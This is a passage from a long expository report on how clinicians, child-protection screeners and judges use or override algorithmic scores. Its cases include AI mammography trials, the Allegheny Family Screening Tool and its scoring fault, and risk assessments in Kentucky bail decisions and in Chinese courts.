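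The programme has gained 12 diagnoses and lost seven. As in other AI-first workflows, no record identifies the seven women whose diagnoses were lost. A randomized trial can show that the gains outweigh the losses, but it can't measure each separately.

Like the Lahore trials, Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had far more errors than a usable product would. Each suggestion also took the same form as the answer the radiologist had to give, which made it easy to adopt. In MASAI, by contrast, a score of 10 meant only that about one in 14 such women had cancer, so the right decision in most of these cases was still to clear the woman.

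MASAI's radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest-risk flag, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 with that flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. These counts don't show how many of the other 301 also had cancer.

Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false-positive rate that the software did not introduce a harmful automation bias. The rate is good evidence that radiologists didn't recall everyone with a high score. A low score could also lead a radiologist to overlook a tumour, but the false-positive rate would barely reflect this, because the programme counts the woman as healthy until her cancer appears. The interval-cancer result makes a large overall harm unlikely, but a larger gain among women with high scores could hide a modest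 loss among women with low scores.

The balance might also change over time. The advantage in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to the software and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead to over-reliance.

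*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A low score therefore could not make a radiologist less careful, but two radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

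### A second look when software and radiologist disagree

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so software there can add a human reading instead of removing one. McCabe and colleagues published a study of such a system in *Radiology* in July 2026, which Hall (2026) covers in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. General radiologists, who read about 70% of American screening mammograms, used the system alongside breast-imaging specialists.

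While the radiologist reads a mammogram, the software draws boxes around suspicious areas and rates how suspicious they are. If the radiologist then decides not to recall a woman whose mammogram the software rates as suspicious, a breast-imaging specialist checks the case in what the vendor calls a Safeguard Review. There is no such review when the radiologist recalls a woman and the software finds nothing suspicious, so the second look can add recalls but not remove them. Cancers that both the radiologist and the software miss don't get a review either.

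*Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026) reports on a study of more than 577,000 mammograms, 95 radiologists and 109 sites. After statistical adjustment, general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the AI system. Specialists using the same system found 4.76 per 1,000, which was not significantly different from their earlier rate. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.40%. For every 1,000 women, they recalled about 13 more and found just over one additional cancer. MASAI's software group had fewer than two additional recalls per 1,000.

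This is weaker evidence than MASAI's. The vendor's conference abstract, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, which appears to describe the same work, compares performance before and after the sites introduced the system. Other changes over that period could have contributed to any difference. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so they can't say how many cancers the system still missed. They also acknowledge that knowing about the Safeguard Review may have changed how often radiologists recalled women. A radiologist might recall more readily to avoid being corrected, or read less carefully because a specialist will check. An editorial published with the study raised concerns about the review's efficiency.

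McCabe works for DeepHealth, which sells the system, and Axente is the company's communications director. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI. The American figures may be accurate despite the vendor's involvement, but they need independent confirmation, preferably from a trial that randomizes women and follows them until the next screening.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

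A prospective trial in Spain (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026) went further than MASAI by letting software classify some examinations as normal without a radiologist. The software scored examinations from 1 to 10 and classified those with scores of 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's support. For the roughly 31,000 women in the trial, the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard reading. The cancer detection rate was 15.2% higher (7.3 against 6.3 per 1,000), and the recall rate was 14.8% higher.

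The trial compared both ways of reading in the same women, so a woman whose score was wrongly low could still be diagnosed through the other reading. She would not have that second route to a diagnosis in a programme that relied on the software alone.

By a rough estimate from MASAI's figures, letting software alone clear the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 would have spared the radiologists about two thirds of their readings and avoided 253 recalls of women without cancer. Some of those women had reported symptoms, and a programme would presumably still examine them. The software would also have missed six of the 244 cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the radiologists use the time saved, since six is far fewer than the 41 extra cancers found in the software group by that point.

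Missed cancers would also be hard to monitor. At the rate in MASAI, radiologists checking a random sample of 5,000 cleared mammograms would expect to find about one cancer. A programme would have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and look up the scores the software gave those patients' earlier mammograms.

A more cautious approach lets software decide only when its confidence is high and has radiologists read the uncertain cases. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a test of this approach on Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018. Detection and recall were similar to those of double reading, but the test was a simulation on old images.

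Any such system also depends on the threshold someone sets. Transpara's calibration was supposed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in MASAI 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service ran Google's mammography software on current cases without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold. A shift like that changes how many women get a second reader in MASAI, and how many get any reader in a system where software alone clears the low scores.

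## Child-protection staff and the Allegheny risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, child-protection staff make more than 80 decisions a day about whether to investigate a reported family. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score for most of these reports. As in the Swedish mammography trial, the score affects how much attention a case gets. A high score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor intervenes.

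### From the phone call to the decision

The tool covers reports of neglect, which range from poor hygiene to inadequate housing and which the county may investigate or dismiss. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool doesn't apply to allegations of physical or sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

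Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's Department of Human Services, describes the process in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. A call screener takes the report, checks it with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone missing from the household. When the file has complete information on the people, the allegations, and the children's risk and safety, the screener runs the tool. It produces a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the likelihood that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.)

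This order falls between AI-first and human-first. The screener has heard the caller and looked into the family's history before the score appears, but hasn't yet recorded a decision. What happens next depends on the score and the children's ages:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice in place of the number | Investigate |
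| 1–12 | All aged 7 or over | A "low-risk protocol" notice | Dismiss |
| Any other combination | | The number | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted only 61% of the high-risk flags. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can't influence the findings.

The county's records contain the displayed score, the decision and later events such as foster care, so outside researchers have been able to study the overrides. The county's description of the override rule doesn't mention any duty to write down a reason, but overriding still takes more effort than agreeing. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing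 required. The county acknowledges this in its summary of the study.

### When a fault put wrong scores on the screen

In the tool's first year, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the one shown to the screener.

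Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool's launch. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about those. At the time, a score of 18 or more for foster-care placement gave a call the label "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still dismiss the call with a supervisor's approval.

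| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | around 30% |

Staff followed more than half of the mistaken labels. Some of those families probably warranted a visit anyway, since staff investigated 45% of calls overall and a call wrongly scored at 18 might have had a correct score of 17. But staff rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, not much more than the 34% of all labels they rejected.

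Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings suggest that this was good judgment. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

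The fault affected the tool's queries but left the county's records intact, so screeners could see earlier reports that the model had counted as zero. Staff had also heard the call. When a score was too high, they had less evidence of the error, because the file contained no overlooked history that would reveal it. They may also have been more willing to risk an unnecessary visit than to leave a child in danger.

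The results don't show that staff recognised the errors, because someone who ignored the score and read the file would also have investigated the underestimated calls more often. Staff did use the score, since after the launch they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, up from 58% before. Most likely, they gave the score some weight and the file more. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that staff corrected for it without knowing it was there. The researchers add that displaying the inputs could also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

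In this study, a score is "wrong" if the displayed value differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular child's safety, and staff responses to the fault don't show how often they catch that kind of mistake.

### The racial gap under the tool and under the staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool between August 2016 and May 2018. After they finished the paper, the county told them that it used different data for its own analyses and sent them a new dataset. They re-ran everything in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, which gives these shares of children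 investigated:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Under the hypothetical rule, every child the tool rated high-risk would be investigated. That is 58% of the children, considerably more than staff investigated, and the higher rate could account for some of the extra gap. However, a much stricter rule, limited to calls labelled mandatory, would cover 26% of the children and still leave a gap of 11.7 points (32.5% against 20.8%). The choice of threshold therefore doesn't explain why the tool alone produces a larger gap than the staff.

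It is less clear which decisions were better. A gap could reflect a real difference in need, or result from records that contain more about families who have used public services. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because the decision to investigate can itself affect whether a child ends up in foster care.

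The interviews suggest that staff departed from the score because they wanted to know whether something was wrong in the home now, whereas the tool estimates the chance of removal over two years. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The screener said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The model's inputs included criminal records, so old convictions could add to a family's score. Screeners who discounted them would have judged some families to be at lower risk, and could have narrowed the racial gap without intending to.

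The county compares its staff's decisions with those they made before the tool existed. Allegheny County DHS cites a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in which the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among the highest-risk reports. Among the families investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so this is also the developers' reply. The study used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison, which makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after count, but it still relies on the two kinds of report being ones that would otherwise have followed similar trends.

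The two sides are largely compatible, because a tool can have a large racial gap of its own and still help staff narrow theirs if they use it selectively. The size of the improvement is more doubtful. Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change across all discretionary reports up to 2018. The county's largest figure is for the highest-risk reports, and its data run to December 2020 and include a later version of the tool.

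Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, defends the tool in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, arguing that nobody should have to make around 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county says that screeners without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

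### A randomized trial of a similar score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested whether children are safer when a risk score is available, which the evidence above does not show. They studied a score from the same group of developers in Larimer County, Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have the score either available or unavailable whenever someone reported the family.

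Teams of about five staff decided together. They heard the full report read aloud and then looked up the score. It ran from 1 to 20 and came without an explanation, a recommendation or a default. The model relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and had no information about the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore score 1 while the caller described sexual abuse, an allegation the county was legally required to investigate. The staff knew what information went into the score and had practised with examples like this.

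Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, though the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. They found no significant change in removals or in new reports about the same children.

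Staff seem to have got these results by choosing better among children with similar scores. They were not just following the score, since they investigated about 30% of children with or without it and did not investigate high scorers more often. When staff had the score, investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom staff chose not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

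Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, which left more time to consider what had changed. Notes from the meetings give this some support. When the score was available, staff were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded staff to think about the family's history.

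The trial is also relevant to Allegheny's default. When staff did not have the score, children who would have scored 20 but whom staff did not investigate later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A rule requiring an investigation might have protected some of them. When staff could see the score, the children they did not investigate despite a 20 suffered only 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average, so requiring an investigation would have added little to what staff were already doing. The comparison involves few children, and the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

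The trial provides much less evidence about race. It included roughly 170 Black children, and the reductions in health disparities are not statistically distinguishable from zero in the February 2026 version of the paper. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result that came from a software error. Allegheny County's 2024 review cites the 2022 draft for a 56% reduction in the racial gap in injury hospitalisations, a figure that now needs more caution. The trial is part of a research programme led by two of the tool's developers.

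### Why these staff corrected errors that doctors missed

Allegheny's screeners compare well with the Lahore doctors, who often accepted errors planted in a language model's advice, but the tests were very different. The Lahore errors were designed to be clinically significant, while most of the scores displayed in Allegheny were right or nearly right. The screeners also followed 57% of the mistaken labels, so they resisted fewer than half of them.

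Screeners probably succeed mostly because they have information that the score doesn't use. A screener who sees a score of 6 still has to judge the caller's report that a toddler was left alone overnight. A chatbot's diagnosis, by contrast, comes with an interpretation of the same facts the doctor has to interpret, and a well-written argument can make a wrong diagnosis look better supported than it is. Larimer's developers and local officials limited the model's inputs, partly to remind staff that their own knowledge mattered.

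Familiarity with the tool is a weaker explanation. According to the county's summary of Kawakami and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran it again with slightly different information to work out how it behaved. But they knew the work itself, and those employed before August 2016 had learned to judge a call and a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. That question now applies to a large part of the workforce, because the tool launched ten years ago and the profession has high turnover.

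Staff rejected wrong labels more often than right ones, and distrust alone wouldn't produce that difference. Distrust can make people reject errors without helping them tell errors from good advice, so a sceptical office could override about as many labels with much worse judgment. If one mandatory label in five had been wrong, the rejection rates above imply that staff would have rejected about 9 wrong labels and 25 right ones out of every 100 labels. Some of those 25 rejections would surely have been sensible, because a correct score doesn't account for everything a screener knows.

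### The tool since those studies

Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the system as still in use, but the rules have changed since the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe no default for low scores in 2016 and 2017, so a screener who thought a score was too low could recommend an investigation without an override. Under the current rules, a score of 12 or below makes dismissal the default if all the children are at least 7. Staff were best at correcting scores that were too low, and in these households that correction now requires an override.

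In a newer randomized trial, staff responded to a score more directly than they did in Larimer. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a 14-month evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The drop in reports is encouraging, but some of it could be because children in foster care were no longer in the homes people had been reporting.

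Allegheny County DHS plans to give screeners feedback on overrides that improved or weakened their decisions. That would help them learn when to trust their own judgment over the score. The plan doesn't mention feedback on wrong scores they accepted, so a screener who never overrides the tool could keep accepting its mistakes without learning of them.

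## Judges who must explain a departure in Kentucky and in China

Allegheny County's published rules let a supervisor override the risk score's default without writing down why. A 2011 Kentucky law was slightly stricter. It presumed that most defendants, identified by a risk score, should leave jail without paying bail, and it required judges who decided otherwise to give a reason. Press reports in 2022 described a much stricter rule in China, under which judges had to consult AI in every case and justify any disagreement in writing. Having to explain a disagreement might make judges think harder before departing from the software's recommendation, but it might also make them agree because agreeing is less work.

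### Kentucky's score and the presumption of release

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The usual condition is money bail, a sum that the defendant must post before leaving jail. Those who can't raise it stay in jail. They may lose their jobs and homes, and they are likely to plead guilty to get out, according to *From Bail Bondsmen to Risk Assessments* (Ceesay, 2016). Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade when the legislature passed House Bill 463 (HB 463), which took effect on June 8, 2011.

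Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version in use in 2011 was a checklist that the state's pretrial service built by fitting a statistical model to court records, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. An officer interviewed the defendant after booking and answered yes-or-no questions about missed court dates, pending cases, the seriousness of the charge, a local address and means of support. The answers produced a score from 0 to 24, where up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

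Within 24 hours, the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points behind it, and decided in a few minutes.

Discussing the risk level in this conversation had been optional, but HB 463 required the officer and the judge to do it. Under the bill, a low or moderate level also came with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail, while a high level came with none.

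About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate bands, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. The state set the cutoff for recommending release at 14, although a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The checklist's predictions stayed the same, so the new recommendation reflected how much risk the legislature would accept and added no information about any defendant.

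### Which departures needed a reason

*Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), is strictly worded. If a defendant poses a low risk, "the court shall order the defendant released on unsecured bond" or on his or her own recognizance. An unsecured bond is a promise to pay if the defendant doesn't appear, and recognizance is a promise to return to court. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same terms, but the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

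However, the judge decides who is low-risk. The 2011 section doesn't mention a score, and the later text in the Kentucky Revised Statutes requires only that the court "consider the pretrial risk assessment". If a judge hears "moderate" and concludes that the defendant will probably flee, the presumption no longer applies to that defendant. On this reading, the judge has departed from the recommendation without disobeying the statute.

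The duty to give a reason was also light. According to Albright, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer over the phone.

HB 463 did require written reasons for other decisions. Defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail earned a credit of $100 a day towards it. A judge who refused to release someone through this credit because of flight risk or danger had to document the reasons in a written order. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required a written order when a judge refused to release a defendant whose drug charge would probably lead to probation. That presumption was based on the charge, not the risk score. A Kentucky judge therefore had to write more to deny a defendant release through the credit than to reject the risk assessment.

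A bill in the Kentucky Legislature (2015) would have closed this gap by requiring clear and convincing evidence of flight risk or danger, and a written finding "citing reasons specific to the defendant". That last phrase matters most because a judge can call almost anyone a flight risk. The later text of the section lacks the requirement, and *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, the version in the Kentucky Revised Statutes as of January 2025, still ties the written order to the daily credit.

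### Release rates after the law, and the comparison with Virginia

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, evaluated Kentucky's law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared her results with those of a sentencing reform in Virginia. Virginia adopted a risk score statewide in 2002 to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk and divert them from prison or jail, usually to probation or a community sanction. The score covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

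| | Kentucky | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release before trial | Sentence |
| Change if judges had always followed the recommendation | 37 points more released | Up to 25% more diverted |
| Actual change | From 63% released to 67% | From 34% diverted to 33% |
| How often the median judge followed it | 37% | About 40% |
| Most lenient judges | Over 70% | Almost 70% |
| Strictest judges | Almost never | Around 20% |

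(The brief gives the rise from 63% to 67% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, whereas Stevenson's article gives it for all defendants. With nine in ten defendants in those two bands, the distinction makes little difference.)

Kentucky's release rate rose slightly after the reform, but within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level. In Virginia, the incarceration rate among eligible offenders rose only from 81% to 82%.

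The law initially had a larger effect on money bail than on release. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Overall release rose by 4 points, which suggests that roughly two thirds of the additional people released without posting bail would otherwise have paid it and been released anyway. Avoiding that payment still helps a poor family, but it does little to reduce the jail population, which was the purpose of the law.

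These are comparisons of whole states before and after a reform, so other changes could have hidden part of the effect. The differences among judges are harder to attribute to other causes. Kentucky's judges were given risk levels from the same checklist and worked under the same presumption, yet some granted release without money bail to most of the recommended defendants while others granted it to almost none. Local caseloads may explain some of this range, but surely not all of it.

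Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the cause may lie in how judges keep their jobs. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face angry voters, but nobody notices when a harmless person stays in jail. The brief contrasts both states with New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges. Jail populations there fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. The reform also changed much besides the score, so the contrast is only suggestive.

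### Recommendations as cover for a judge

The recommendation had an effect even though judges mostly ignored it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated this effect from that of the score, using about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. Judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new from the recommendation, so if advice works only by informing people, their decisions shouldn't have changed.

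In Kentucky, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But judges did not have to hear the risk level before June 2011, and some may not have. For those judges, the law introduced the score and the recommendation together.

To deal with this, Albright compared defendants just above and below the cut-offs. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those who scored 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the officer called those who scored 13 "moderate" and those who scored 14 "high", and because those who scored 14 had more felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the estimated effect of the recommendation.

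At the cut-off between 5 and 6, the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there was 9.9 percentage points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which implies that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before it became mandatory. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation increased release without money by 30% to 40% for defendants near the upper cut-off. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got such release, so the increase amounts to five or six people in a hundred.

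These comparisons are noisy because the period before the law lasted less than three months, but a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges would almost certainly have known without being told that people facing a misdemeanour charge with no risk factors were low risk, yet release without money still rose by about 15 points for this group.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who gets the blame. In a simplified version of the underlying model, a judge sets money bail when

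p<sub>m</sub> × c<sub>m</sub> > p<sub>d</sub> × c<sub>d</sub>

Here p<sub>m</sub> is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, and c<sub>m</sub> is how bad that outcome is for the judge. Similarly, p<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and c<sub>d</sub> is how bad the detention is for the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay. If a bad release rates 5 for the judge and a detention rates 1, the products are 0.75 and 0.50, and the judge sets bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, a bad release may rate only 3. The left side then falls to 0.45, and the judge releases the defendant even though the risk of misconduct is unchanged.

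Fear of blame can also make judges more likely to detain defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The scores probably did not become more informative just before the vote, so this pattern supports an explanation based on public scrutiny.

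Still, the Kentucky study didn't measure blame. Judges may have changed their decisions because the legislature had told them to, because a recommendation anchors people's judgment even when they don't need its information, or because giving a reason was a nuisance. An abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for Albright's paper refers only to changes in "the cost of certain decisions", which would include effort as well as reputation.

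### Departures for Black and white defendants

Albright reports in slides on the Kentucky research that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that HB 463 widened the racial gap in bail decisions in two ways. Judges in whiter counties adopted the new default more readily than judges in counties with more Black residents, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who followed it. This could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The same judge was also more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

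The second finding could reflect racial bias, or facts about the alleged incident that the checklist omitted and the judge heard on the telephone. No one can tell which from two spoken words. A written reason specific to the defendant at least gives a defence lawyer something to contest, and lets a researcher compare what judges wrote about Black and white defendants with the same checklist total.

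In Allegheny County, the racial gap was smaller in the staff's decisions than in the tool's recommendations. But departures can also widen a gap, as they did in Kentucky, particularly when the recommendation is lenient and people benefit only if a judge is willing to follow it.

### Whether having to give a reason constrained anyone

The duty to explain a departure probably constrained very few judges, since most could meet it by repeating a stock phrase. Adding the 15-point rise to the 31% baseline gives about 46%, so judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases to which it applied. In Stevenson and Doleac's figures, the median judge departed about two thirds of the time.

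The duty to explain a departure may have had a small effect. It began on the same day as the recommendation, so Albright's comparison measures the two together. A few judges may have released a defendant because they had no reason to give for departing from the recommendation, in which case the duty accounts for some of the 15 points. Release rates fell over the following years, which suggests that any such reluctance to depart wore off.

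Kentucky later went further with a programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total time in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme covered less serious cases than HB 463 did, so the effects aren't directly comparable, but its large reduction in detention did not depend on judges accepting a recommendation.

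The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and by that standard most departures were failures. This does not mean that the judges were wrong to depart. Determining whether the departures were also bad predictions about the defendants would require a different kind of study.

### A randomized trial with one judge in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, held a randomized trial of another bail score, the Public Safety Assessment. Albright describes it as a sum of points for nine risk factors, with weights drawn from a dataset of 750,000 observations. The latest published account of the trial is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues. One judge decided the cases and received the tool's scores and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail only in a randomly chosen group.

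The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. The recommendation did little or nothing to make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge did with or without it.

Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person held on cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem because the two groups should contain almost the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail, even though nobody knows that share. Each additional one of these people whom the judge releases without cash bail is therefore one fewer on whom the judge imposes it unnecessarily.

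Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the tool, the judge releases 700 without cash bail, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 don't. With the tool, the judge releases 720, of whom 570 stay out of trouble and 150 don't. The tool has led to ten more releases that went wrong and ten fewer unnecessary demands for cash, so the number of errors is unchanged. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of errors.

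Evaluating the tool by itself is harder. It sometimes recommends release for people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and how they would have behaved without bail is unknown. The researchers could only calculate limits on how well the tool would have done in those cases, so the finding that it did worse is less exact than the comparison between the two groups.

If a tool is less accurate than the judge who uses it, a rule that discourages departures will tend to make decisions worse. That is a reason not to copy a strict duty to explain into Dane County's court. The argument is harder to apply to Kentucky, where one judge could hardly represent all the others. Also, whether a decision counts as an error in the trial depends on what the defendant would do, not on how much jail the public will accept to prevent one missed court date. HB 463 was mainly an answer to that question. A Kentucky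 judge could therefore predict misconduct well and still defeat the law's purpose by requiring cash from everyone with a moderate chance of misconduct.

### What Chinese judges have to consult and explain

In July 2022, the South China Morning Post reported that judges across China had to consult AI in every case, and that a judge who rejected its recommendation had to explain why in writing. Other outlets repeated the claim, often as if China had passed a law requiring this.

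The report drew on a paper by Xu Jianfeng, head of the information centre at the Supreme People's Court, in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper describes the court's "smart court" programme, a nationwide network of software for judges that finds earlier cases, recommends relevant laws, drafts documents and points out apparent mistakes in judgments. It is good evidence of what the court has built and what its officials are proud of. It is much weaker evidence of a legal duty, because only a rule issued by the court or the legislature would bind a judge.

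The court's own rules run counter to the press report. In December 2022, five months after that report, the court issued its Opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts. Under these, AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and its output is only for reference. Judges can choose whether to use AI and can stop at any time. They remain responsible for their judgments. In March 2026, the court again stated that AI only assists.

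The evidence therefore doesn't establish that judges in China have a national duty to consult AI in every case, and such a duty would be hard to reconcile with their right to decline its help. Nor does it establish a national duty to explain every rejection in writing. Some courts may still have imposed such a duty before December 2022, or may do so in practice now, and the Opinions can't rule this out. Judges may also have little practical freedom to ignore the software if their superiors expect them to use it.

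In 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions that impose a narrower duty, which might easily be mistaken for the one in the press report. Judges must search for similar cases when, for example, the rules for deciding a case are unclear, the case is going to the court's adjudication committee, or a court president or division head asks for a search. If a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases", the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. For other similar cases, the court can respond less formally.

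Judges usually carry out these searches with software, and the ranking of the results affects what they read. They must give reasons for distinguishing an earlier judgment, as judges in many countries must, but they don't have to explain why they found the third result more relevant than the first.

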